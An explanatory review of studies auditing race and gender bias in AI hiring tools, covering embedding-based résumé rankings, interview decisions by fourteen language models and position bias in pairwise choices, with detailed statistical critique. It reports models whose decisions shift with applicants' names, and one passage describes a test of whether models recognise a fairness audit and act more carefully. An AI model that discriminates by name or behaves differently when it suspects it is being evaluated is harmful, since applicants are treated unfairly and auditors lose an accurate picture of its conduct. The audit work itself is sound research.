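For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan selected the 10 percent of résumé versions most similar to it. They then ran a chi-square test for each combination of three models and nine occupations, 27 in all, to check whether two groups of names appeared equally often among the selected versions. White names were significantly ahead in 23 of the 27 tests (85.1 percent) and women's names in 3 (11.1 percent). These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, jobs or selected résumés.

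The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tests.

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Men's and women's names | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |

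The two 2s in the top row are reconstructed, because the percentages Wilson and Caliskan give (8.6 for Black names and 6.3 for no difference) don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. But they also report that the results favored Black names only with E5 and only in two occupations, which makes two tests.

Black men did worst. White men were ahead of them in every test, while the comparison between White and Black women was mixed. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a Brookings Institution article, that Black men's names, compared with White men's, were "selected 0% of the time". This figure is the share of tests in which Black men were ahead. The models still selected many résumés with Black men's names.

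### How large the differences were

A statistically significant result can reflect a small difference. The 133 accountant résumés each appear under 80 names, which makes 10,640 versions. The top 10 percent is 1,064 versions for each of the 99 job descriptions, or 105,336 selections in total. If a test counts all of these selections, a split of 50.3 to 49.7 percent is enough for significance. The chi-square test also assumes independent observations, but the same names and résumés recur thousands of times here.

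Two years later, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, pointed out that the 85.1 percent does not measure the size of the disparity. A top 50 with 30 White and 20 Black candidates and a top 50 with no Black candidates could both count as a preference for White names. They reanalyzed the data, calculating impact ratios for White and Black men among the top 50. With GritLM, the ratio averaged 0.763 and was below 0.8, a common American warning level for unequal selection, in 55.41 percent of screening scenarios. In the most extreme scenario it was 0.042, which corresponds to 48 men of one race and 2 of the other.

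These figures lack a baseline for how often the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance. The ratio cannot exceed 1, whichever group is ahead, so chance alone pushes it below 1. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a White or a Black man, the ratio would average about 0.81 and would fall below 0.8 in 48 percent of scenarios. Real rankings are probably more even than coin tosses, because copies of the same résumé have similar scores and tend to enter the top 50 together. The true baseline is therefore probably lower than 48 percent, but until it is known, nobody can tell how much of the 55 percent is due to race.

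Wilson and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off of 0.666, which reduced the share of discriminatory scenarios to 20.72 percent. They chose it because they take 20 against 30 to be the smallest significant split of 50 places. But the ordinary chi-square test against an even split gives 20 against 30 a value of 2, below the 3.84 needed for significance. The smallest significant split is 18 against 32, a ratio of 0.56.

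### Rare names and short résumés

The direction of the results is harder to attribute to chance, since all 27 tests favoured White men over Black men. But the names differed in frequency as well as race. Wilson and Caliskan deliberately chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black ones in Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. They did this to match the ratio of White to Black residents in the United States.

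The result reversed when the comparison used the 40 White names that were about as rare as the Black names. Black names were ahead in 14 of the 27 tests and White names in 6. The main finding therefore depends on how common the names are.

The reversal doesn't prove that frequency was the only cause, because the rarer White names differ in other ways. They include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest a very old applicant, and Elmer, which is on the women's list. The counts also include every use of a word, so the count for May includes the month and the count for Kenya includes the country. Mohammad and Teddy each appear about 4.6 million times as single words, but "Teddy Williams" appears 3,935 times in Dolma and "Mohammad Williams" three times.

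Black Americans' names are rarer in text, so results from the first set of names are closer to what would happen to real applicants, whatever the cause. Researchers who want to know whether a model reacts to race itself need names that are equally common and suggest the same age and class, and neither set meets those conditions.

Résumé length also affected the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the number of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 17 to 23. A name makes up a larger share of a short text, so it should change the vector more. The additional differences all favoured women, raising the number of tests in their favour from 3 to 9. Black names also gained, with 9 tests favouring them and 17 favouring White names. These shifts are hard to explain as a simple preference for White men's names, because a stronger name signal should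 have increased that preference.

### Identity, or any change of text?

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested whether a typing error changes a résumé's ranking as much as a different name does. They used four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They mainly used 525 synthetic résumés, which they ranked for real job postings from LinkedIn. They took the top résumés for a posting, changed one detail, and counted how many fell out of the top group.

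Changing the name to one associated with another race or sex removed an average of 45.75 percent of the résumés in the top five. Replacing a name with another of similar frequency from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another, removed about as many, so the first figure alone doesn't show discrimination by race or sex.

Edits unrelated to names also disrupted the rankings. Replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 72.76 percent of the top five résumés off the list produced by Mistral's model. Averaged over all four models and several list lengths, this edit removed 28 percent of the top-ranked résumés, compared with 32 percent for a change of race or gender. Replacing ten random characters with neighbouring keys, to imitate typing errors, generally had a smaller effect.

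The size of these effects depends partly on the candidates. The synthetic résumés were mostly for technology jobs and resembled each other, so a small change in score could move one past several others in the ranking. With 1,175 more varied résumés from a public dataset, name changes removed 25 percent.

The direction of the name change affected the results, which suggests that the models weren't reacting only to changed text. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63.28 percent of the top five, while the opposite change removed 27.93 percent. The other three models were more likely to drop a résumé when a woman's name became a man's. For race, those three dropped more résumés when a White name became a Black one, while Mistral's model dropped more when a Black name became a White one.

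Race and gender also affect the rankings, beyond the general instability, but the effect varies by model. When the researchers ranked all the versions together, White men were the largest group in Mistral's top 10 percent for 73 percent of postings, and White women for 5 percent. In the top 10 percent from Cohere's model, White women were the largest group for 48 percent of postings, and Black men for 4 percent. Models that answer in words often favour other groups.

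Seshadri and colleagues also ran a test like Wilson and Caliskan's and found that the result depends heavily on whether job postings are tested separately or pooled. When they tested each posting separately, an average of 3.66 percent had a significantly uneven mix of groups, less than the 5 percent that chance would normally produce. When they pooled the seven postings for each occupation, the figure rose to 30.68 percent, although the rankings were the same. Pooling makes small, consistent differences easier to detect, but it also counts the same résumés repeatedly as if they were new evidence.

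Two of the four researchers work at Cohere. Its embedding model lost the fewest résumés after a name change but did worst of the four models on the test of uneven groups.

The same team asked six language models to summarise résumés. They compared the summaries by length, readability, sentiment, subjectivity and regard, a measure of how favourably a text portrays a group. Changing gender rarely made a statistically significant difference. Changing race made a significant difference in 16.76 percent of statistical tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the most affected model, and in none for Cohere's Command-R, which had also written the synthetic résumés. Six recruitment professionals confirmed that they cared about differences between summaries, but the summaries they compared had been deliberately made different, for example in whether they included numbers. Whether recruiters would notice the subtler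 differences caused by a name is unknown.

*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) compares how much name changes and other edits to a text change its ColBERTv2 score. This model keeps a vector for every token, finds the most similar document token for each query token, and adds up the similarities. Swapping names such as Emily and Lakisha in short professional profiles changed the score by 11.4 percent on average. Replacing Emily with an invented word such as Zephyrox changed it by 13.7 percent, swapping Harvard for Stanford by 4.7 percent, and replacing "ten" with another number by 1.5 percent.

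These results show that some edits matter more than others. They also show that a name can have a large effect for reasons other than race, since Zephyrox has no racial association. The comparison used only five swaps of each kind, and a name has more weight in a one-sentence profile than in a full résumé. Kong also tried to predict each name's effect from other names. Spelling predicted it about as well as race and gender did, but spelling is so closely tied to race and gender that this test cannot separate their influence.

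In some languages the job title reveals gender even when the name is removed from the résumé. A French nurse is an *infirmier* or an *infirmière*, and no neutral spelling is in common use. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports that such gendered forms shift rankings more in French, Spanish and German than in English and Dutch.

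### Small score changes, larger rank changes

Some audits of embedding models don't produce a ranking. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) measures gender bias by the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within a profession, and counts higher similarity as less bias. But the biographies describe different people, and the average cannot show who would rank above whom for a job.

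*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) is an audit that does report scores, ranks and shortlists together. Six of the seven researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which has a commercial interest in showing that matching software can pass an audit. For each of five jobs, the researchers used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates, each in a neutral version and nine variants. The variants changed several traits together, including gender, age, disability, languages and distance from work. An embedding model then ranked the candidates.

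| Measure | Range over the nine variants | Pass mark | Variants that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in similarity | +0.0013 to +0.0074 | at most 0.02 | 9 |
| Average change in rank, in places | 4.3 to 5.3 | at most 5 | 8 |
| Candidates who entered or left the top 10 | 1.6% to 3.2% | at most 5% | 9 |
| Share of the original top 10 that stayed | 84% to 92% | at least 80% | 9 |

Similarity scores barely changed on average, but candidates moved four or five places on average, and in the worst case 16 percent of the shortlist changed. This is partly because candidates' scores are close together. If 100 candidates are spread evenly over a range of 0.2, neighbours are 0.002 apart, and a candidate whose similarity changes by 0.01 moves five places. The average change in similarity is also small because gains and losses cancel out.

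The last two rows of the table show the same changes as percentages of different totals. In the worst variants, 8 of the 50 shortlisted candidates lost their places to 8 others. The 16 people affected are 3.2 percent of all 500, but the 8 who lost their places are 16 percent of the shortlist. A system could replace a quarter of its shortlist and still pass by the first measure.

Yashwant and colleagues give the system an overall risk score of 1.5 percent, which they label low risk. The score combines 90 results, 86 of which are passes. Seven of those passes come from comparing the neutral version with itself.

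The audit also doesn't show whether identity caused the changes in rank. A language model wrote each variant, and another extracted the role, skills, education and similar fields before the embedding step. These steps could change the wording for reasons unrelated to identity, and much of the identity information may never have reached the embedding model. The researchers ran the experiment once and didn't compare the variants with neutral résumés rewritten in the same way. They acknowledge that the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

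More seriously, they ranked each variant separately. Older women with a disability, for example, competed only against each other, so ten of every hundred made the shortlist regardless of how the model scored the group. If the model had lowered every similarity score in that variant by 0.015, the order would have stayed the same. All three measures of rank and shortlist would have shown no change, and the drop in similarity would have been within the pass mark of 0.02. In a real pool, where these women compete with everyone else, the same drop could keep many of them from getting an interview.

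## Interview decisions by models released from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues asked 14 language models from eight developers to decide whether each applicant should get an interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names and men. Each later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant racial gap, and most favoured women. The researchers attribute the reversal to changes in post-training, but their experiment can't establish that. Earlier audits of GPT-3.5 found different preferences or none.

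The researchers started with 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, chosen to resemble the mix of employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. For each job they created four candidate profiles, each with a school, a degree, grades and past employers. They made two versions of each profile, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. After they dropped incomplete records, 24,024 pairs remained for each model. For 13 of the models they also compared men with women of the same race, in 48,048 pairs.

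The prompt included the employer, job title, location and date of the advertisement but not its text, so the models had to decide whether a candidate was suitable without a list of duties or requirements.

### From 1,396 changed answers to a gap of 2.12 points

Each pair can have four outcomes. Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which the model says yes to both names, $b$ the number in which only the White name gets a yes, and $c$ the number in which only the Black name does. In the remaining pairs, both get a no. The White names then have $a+b$ yeses among $n$ pairs and the Black names $a+c$, so the callback gap is

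$$\frac{a+b}{n}-\frac{a+c}{n}=\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers.

McNemar's test measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a split at least as uneven as 953 to 443. If race made no difference, some answers would still change, for instance because of one unusual surname, but each change would be as likely to favour the White name as the Black one. The 1,396 changed pairs would then behave like coin tosses. On average, 698 would favour White names, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1{,}396}$, or 18.7. The actual number, 953, is 255 higher, which is more than 13 standard deviations.

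In general, the distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is

$$z=\frac{b-\frac{b+c}{2}}{\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

McNemar's test squares this number after subtracting 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$. The subtraction adjusts for using a smooth curve to approximate counts, which change in whole steps. For GPT-3.5-turbo the result is $509^2/1{,}396$, or 185.6, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

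The test excludes the 22,628 pairs with the same outcome under both names, but these pairs affect the size of the gap. If the researchers had added a million candidates whom the model rejected under both names, the test result would still be 185.6, but the gap would shrink to 0.05 points.

A model can change more answers than another and still have a smaller gap. Google's Gemma-4-31B changed its answer in 547 pairs, and 354 of those changes favoured the Black name, which makes a clear gap of 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, but the changes were split almost evenly, so its gap was only 0.16 points and not significant.

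GPT-oss-120b recommended interviews for about 13 percent of candidates, or roughly 3,100 when they had White names. Some 1,382 of these, about 44 percent, were rejected under the Black name, and slightly more candidates were recommended under the Black name but rejected under the White one. A callback gap near zero can therefore hide many individual decisions that change with the name. Gao and colleagues did not swap one White name for another or rerun unchanged profiles, so race, the particular names and random variation could each explain the changes.

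The results for this model are doubtful. Its answer was yes for 13 percent of candidates in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and kind of profile. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in settings, or in how the researchers extracted the answers, than from the candidates.

### Correcting for fourteen tests

A test at the 5 percent level has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a gap where none exists. If 14 models all treat the names equally and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{14}$, or 51 percent.

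The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. Each model's p-value must then be below 0.36 percent, which raises the threshold for McNemar's test statistic from 3.84 to about 8.5. Gemini-2.5-flash (4.1) and Grok-4.1-fast (5.3) pass the ordinary threshold but not the stricter one, so seven later models, rather than nine, have a significant gap in favour of Black names.

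The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, rather than the chance of having any. It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with a limit of $0.05 \times k/14$. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Grok's p-value of 0.019 is the ninth smallest and passes because it is below its limit of 0.032. Gemini's p-value of 0.041 is the tenth smallest and fails because it exceeds its limit of 0.036.

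Neither correction accounts for the choice of names. Gao and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling job postings, because the four pairs for one posting are not independent. But the same names also recur across thousands of pairs. If callback rates vary between individual names with a standard deviation of 1 point, for reasons unrelated to race, then with 40 first names per race the formula from the discussion of names gives an extra error of $\sqrt{2/40}$, or 0.22 points. That would put the smaller gaps in doubt, but not the 3.01-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B or the 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo.

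### Race and gender gaps by model

The table lists the callback gaps in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. A dagger marks gaps that remain statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction. The share of yes answers comes from the race test.

| Model | Year | Yes answers | Race gap | Gender gap |
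|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12† | +1.92† |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80† |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61† | −1.85† |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01† | −0.84† |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53† |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70† | −0.41† |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68† |
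| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04† | −2.12† |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04† | −0.63† |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67† | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60† | −0.67† |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

None of the 13 later models significantly favours White names, and none of the 12 with gender results significantly favours men. This consistency across models is stronger evidence than a small gap in any single model.

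The gaps are harder to compare because the models accept very different shares of candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent, so candidates with Black names were about 2 percent less likely than those with White names to get an interview, but about a quarter more likely to be rejected. An employer could hardly use a model that accepts nine in ten candidates as a filter. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 25 percent of candidates, including about 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, a gap of 5.80 points. Dividing the men's rate by the women's gives an impact ratio of 0.79. By this measure, the disparity against men is the largest in the experiment, and the ratio is just below the American warning level of 0.8.

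The preference for women may also depend on the task. The Register (2025) ran a headline that open models favour men. The study it covered used 332,044 real job advertisements and six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which favoured women in Gao and colleagues' test.

### Four audits of GPT-3.5

The claim of a reversal depends entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the panel that favoured White names. Three earlier teams also tested GPT-3.5, and none found the same preferences. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked the model whether résumés suited a job category. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used applications for teaching jobs. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, used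 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs.

| Audit | Answer required | GPT-3.5 and race | GPT-3.5 and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veldanda and colleagues | Yes or no, for a job category | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Minority applicants higher | Women higher |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men lower than White men | Women higher |
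| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no, for an interview | White names higher | Men higher |

Some of the disagreement could come from differences between versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI updated several times under the same name. Gao and colleagues don't say which version they used. If it was the last one, from January 2024, their "2023" model is only about two months older than Claude 3 Haiku. But version differences can't explain all of the disagreement, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same June 2023 version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none.

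The null result of Veldanda and colleagues may reflect a small sample. They took 334 real résumés from information technology, teaching and construction, and tested each under four names, one each for a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man and a White man. Because every résumé appeared under all four names, Gao and colleagues are mistaken to object that differences in education and experience among the résumés make it hard to isolate race.

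The study's main weakness is that its statistical test could easily miss small gaps. GPT-3.5's share of yes answers differed between Black and White names by 1.0 points for information technology, 2.1 for teaching and 1.6 for construction. These differences are about as large as the gap that Gao and colleagues later called significant, though the published figures don't show which race got more yes answers. The study had only 668 résumé versions per race and used Fisher's exact test, which ignores that the versions come in pairs. With about a third of the résumés suitable for each category, a gap had to reach roughly 5 points to count as significant.

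A paired test could have detected much smaller gaps. A difference of 2.1 percentage points is a net change of 14 pairs out of 668. If only those 14 pairs changed, McNemar's test would give $13^2/14$, or 12.1, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The task also left little room for bias, because it is fairly obvious whether a résumé belongs to a teacher. Deciding whether that teacher deserves an interview would require judgement. The design could still detect large effects. Anthropic's Claude, one of the other models, accepted far fewer suitable résumés when they mentioned a pregnancy.

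Gaebler and colleagues gave the models much more text. They obtained real applications to a Texas school district, kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and transcribed the interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities so that a historically Black or women's college could not contradict the name. The models summarized each applicant's qualifications before rating the applicant.

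All eight models rated women slightly higher than men on average, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than White ones. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Haiku, so a preference for women and minorities already existed in models from 2023.

With GPT-3.5, this result persisted through each of four changes to the prompt: removing the summary, removing the interview, adding an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidance, and replacing the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. So neither the summary nor the interview can explain the disagreement with Gao and colleagues on its own. The remaining possible explanations are the type of job, the rating scale, the names and the model version. Many teachers are women, and schools often say they want diverse staff, which could make a model respond differently to applicants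 for a teaching job than to applicants for an analyst's job at a large company.

An and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly chosen experience, education and skills, and gave each one a single random name instead of using pairs. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but differences between résumés add noise, so this method needs a much larger sample than pairs do. On a 100-point scale, GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and White women 0.22 higher, while Black men scored 0.30 lower.

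GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five on the 100-point scale, so an average loss of 0.30 points could mean that 6 percent of Black men lost five points. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35 percent of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, while White women were 1.4 percentage points more likely and Black women 1.7.

The racial results of An and colleagues and Gao and colleagues may be partly compatible. If the racial gap that Gao and colleagues found was concentrated among men, then both experiments found a disadvantage for Black men, but Gao and colleagues report only the average across both sexes. The gender results contradict each other, since GPT-3.5 favoured women in one experiment and men in the other. An and colleagues gave the model only a job title in their main test, but they got similar results when they added a full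 job advertisement, with or without an equal opportunity statement, so the missing job text is unlikely to explain the difference. Asking for a score may draw out different associations than asking for a yes-or-no answer, but only an experiment that gives the same résumés to the same model in both formats could show that.

The journal version of the study, published in 2025, adds four models. An and colleagues report that the five models scored women higher and that many scored Black men lower. The lower scores for Black men conflict with the general preference for Black names in models from 2024 onwards, although the two experiments share no model from that period. The wording of job advertisements could matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes models that favoured non-White candidates when a posting used inclusive language and penalised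 them when it emphasised cultural fit. That experiment stated each candidate's race, which may have a stronger effect than a name.

### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues propose that developers' efforts to make models fairer first turned a preference for White names into one for Black names, and then moved the models towards neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues say the cause of their own results is unclear but suspect post-training. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) similarly suggests that attempts to remove bias may have overcompensated. The idea is plausible because developers do train models to avoid discrimination, but none of these teams tested it.

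GPT-3.5-turbo had also gone through post-training, and in 2023 Veldanda and colleagues used this to explain why it showed no racial or gender bias. Post-training in general can't explain both the absence of bias in GPT-3.5 and its presence. At most, a particular change in post-training could explain the difference between GPT-3.5 and its successors, but the developers haven't published enough detail to identify one.

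The later models don't move steadily towards neutrality. The average race gap is 1.03 points in favour of Black names for the four models from 2024, 0.53 for the five from 2025 and 0.86 for the four from 2026. GLM-5.1, the newest model, has the second-largest gap in that direction. OpenAI's sequence from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini does fit a trend towards neutrality, but it includes only three models. Meta's two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, came out within months of each other but had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, so release date alone is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

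Gao and colleagues also say that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, as would be expected if the two preferences had a common cause. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women but no significant racial gap, and Llama-3.1-8B has the largest preference for Black names but only a moderate one for women.

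A proper test would vary only post-training. Some developers publish a model both before and after this stage, so researchers could give both versions the same pairs and compare the probabilities they assign to "yes" and "no". This works even when the earlier version can't reliably follow instructions. If the preference for Black names appeared only in the later version, post-training would be the likely cause. To find out which part was responsible, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without the material meant to reduce bias.

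The selection of models also limits the conclusions. Many are small or inexpensive versions, such as Haiku, mini and flash, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. Employers who screen thousands of applicants may well choose cheap models and quick answers, so the results are relevant to them. The results are weaker evidence about a developer's best model with reasoning turned on.

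### Larger models in 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five larger models in September 2026: Qwen3.5-397B (which Gao and colleagues had also tested), Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model 12 invented résumés under 40 names and asked for a yes-or-no interview decision and, separately, a rating from 1 to 5. They also tested loan applications and medical cases, and had the models rank candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

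In interview decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran found a callback gap of 0.2 percentage points between Black and White names, with a confidence interval that rules out a gap above about half a point. Each race had only 600 answers across the five models, so 0.2 points is about one answer. An estimate this precise from so few answers means that the names almost never changed a decision. The models may have ignored the names, or most of the 12 résumés may have been so clearly good or bad that a name made no difference. Gao and colleagues used thousands of different profiles, which gave them many more borderline candidates and could explain why they found a gap of 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-397B. Vohra and Ravikiran don't report a separate interview result for that model.

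Résumés with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names on the five-point scale, which may reflect a small preference in the same direction as Gaebler and colleagues found. The difference would be statistically significant on an ordinary test, but not after correction. With reasoning turned on for two models, their difference fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be due to chance. If the drop is real, audits run without reasoning overstate the gaps in models that employers use with reasoning.

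Models might also behave more carefully if they recognise an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been. For single applications, the models never mentioned a fairness test when they answered in their own words. When they chose from a list that included "a test of fairness", the rate at which they picked it ranged from 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seeing the option probably prompted the answer, since the models also chose it often for groups of applications that contained no racial or gender contrast.

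## Choosing between two equally qualified candidates

A screening model that gives men and women nearly the same match scores can still favour women when it has to pick one of two candidates. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found this in 22 models from 2024 and early 2025. The order of the candidates in the prompt also affected the choice, about twice as much as their names did.

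Rozado had 13 language models write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. For each job description, every model received two CVs from the same occupation, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and chose the better-qualified candidate. The names were then swapped, and the model chose again without seeing its first choice. One CV may well be better than the other, but each appears once under each name, so a model that ignored the names would pick women half the time.

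The models picked women in 56.9 percent of 30,690 valid choices. To see what this means for individual pairs, let $w$ be the share of CV pairs in which the woman wins both times and $m$ the share in which the man does. In all other pairs, each wins once. Women's share of the choices is then

$$w+\frac{1-w-m}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{w-m}{2},$$

so $w-m$ is 13.8 percentage points. In at least one pair in seven, the woman won whichever CV she had. The impact ratio is 43.1/56.9, or 0.76.

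The preference appeared in all 70 occupations, though for carpenters it was too small to distinguish from chance. It was stronger in occupations where more American workers are women, with a correlation of 0.48. Larger models and reasoning models were no less biased than the others.

Rozado reports a significant preference for women in every model, but his test is too lenient. It treats the women chosen and the men chosen as two separate samples, even though choosing a woman always means rejecting a man. This inflates the test statistic by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from about 24 to 34. The overall result is still clearly significant after correction. But with about 1,400 choices per model, a model that picked women 52 percent of the time would show a significant preference under his test and not under a standard one.

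### How a small preference decides a choice

When the same models rated each CV alone on a scale of 1 to 10, they rated women only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men. The difference was not significant for any single model.

Even so small a preference can decide a choice between similar candidates. Suppose a woman's name adds $\delta$ points to a model's opinion of a CV, and the difference in quality between the two CVs follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $s$. The woman wins with probability

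$$P(\text{woman chosen})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table shows the result when a name is worth a tenth of a point.

| Typical difference between the CVs ($s$) | Score gap ($\delta$) | Women chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 points | 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.2 points | 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 points | 0.1 | 98% |

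The 56.9 percent figure therefore depends on how similar the CVs are. The same models would probably show a smaller gap between very unequal candidates and a larger one between nearly identical finalists.

This mechanism doesn't explain the whole result. By the same formula, a rating difference of 0.09 standard deviations would give women at most about 54 percent of the choices. Either whole-number ratings are too coarse to record the full preference, or seeing two candidates together strengthens it.

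Evidence from outside hiring supports the second explanation. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of chatbot answers. They rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The new style reversed the models' preference 35 percent of the time when they compared the answers directly, but only 9 percent of the time when they scored each answer separately. When two answers were equally good, the models gave them identical scores 85 to 93 percent of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties.

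A second experiment suggests that models favour women more when assigning good outcomes than when assigning bad ones. Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for good outcomes, such as promotions and university places, and for bad ones, such as layoffs and evictions. The study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, was done for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. The prompts stated each person's gender. Women received 56.4 percent of the good outcomes, or 54.1 percent when only the names indicated gender. If the models simply favoured women, men should have received about 56 percent of the bad outcomes, but they received 51.3 percent.

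One possible explanation is that the models also tend to name the woman whatever the question is. If this tendency and the favouritism add up, the favouritism accounts for 3.9 points and the tendency for 2.6. Together they produce the 6.4-point effect for good outcomes, allowing for rounding, and they mostly cancel out for bad ones (−1.3 points). This is only a rough guess, because the good and bad scenarios also differ in other ways. When names were the only sign of ethnicity, the models chose Black, White, Asian and Hispanic people about equally often for good outcomes.

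### The candidate listed first

In the CV experiment, the models chose the candidate listed first 63.5 percent of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first position and one favoured the second.

Position bias did not create the preference for women, because each name came first once, but it probably made the preference look smaller. Suppose position alone decides 27 percent of the choices, always for the first candidate, and the rest split evenly between the two positions. The first candidate would then win 63.5 percent of the time, as observed. Women would win half of the choices decided by position, so they would have to win 59 percent of the others to reach the observed 56.9 percent overall. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a model picks the first item 80 percent of the time regardless of content and otherwise prefers one kind of text nine times in ten.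 Its measured preference for that text is only 58 percent.

If an audit shows each pair of a man and a woman in both orders, a model that always picks the first candidate will choose the woman exactly half the time and seem fair. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) reports nearly this behaviour in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 18 questions about values. The model favoured the same answer letter in both orders on all of them when it had little room to reason, but on only 22 percent with reasoning turned on. Equal selection rates are therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the audit also reports position bias.

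Running both orders makes it possible to separate the two. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) treats each verdict as a margin in favour of whichever answer comes first. Let $q$ be the preference for answer 1 over answer 2, and $b$ the preference for the first position. The margin is $v_1=q+b$ when answer 1 comes first and $v_2=-q+b$ when it comes second, so

$$q=\frac{v_1-v_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}.$$

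On identical inputs, DeepSeek and Qwen models leaned towards the second position and a Nemotron model towards the first.

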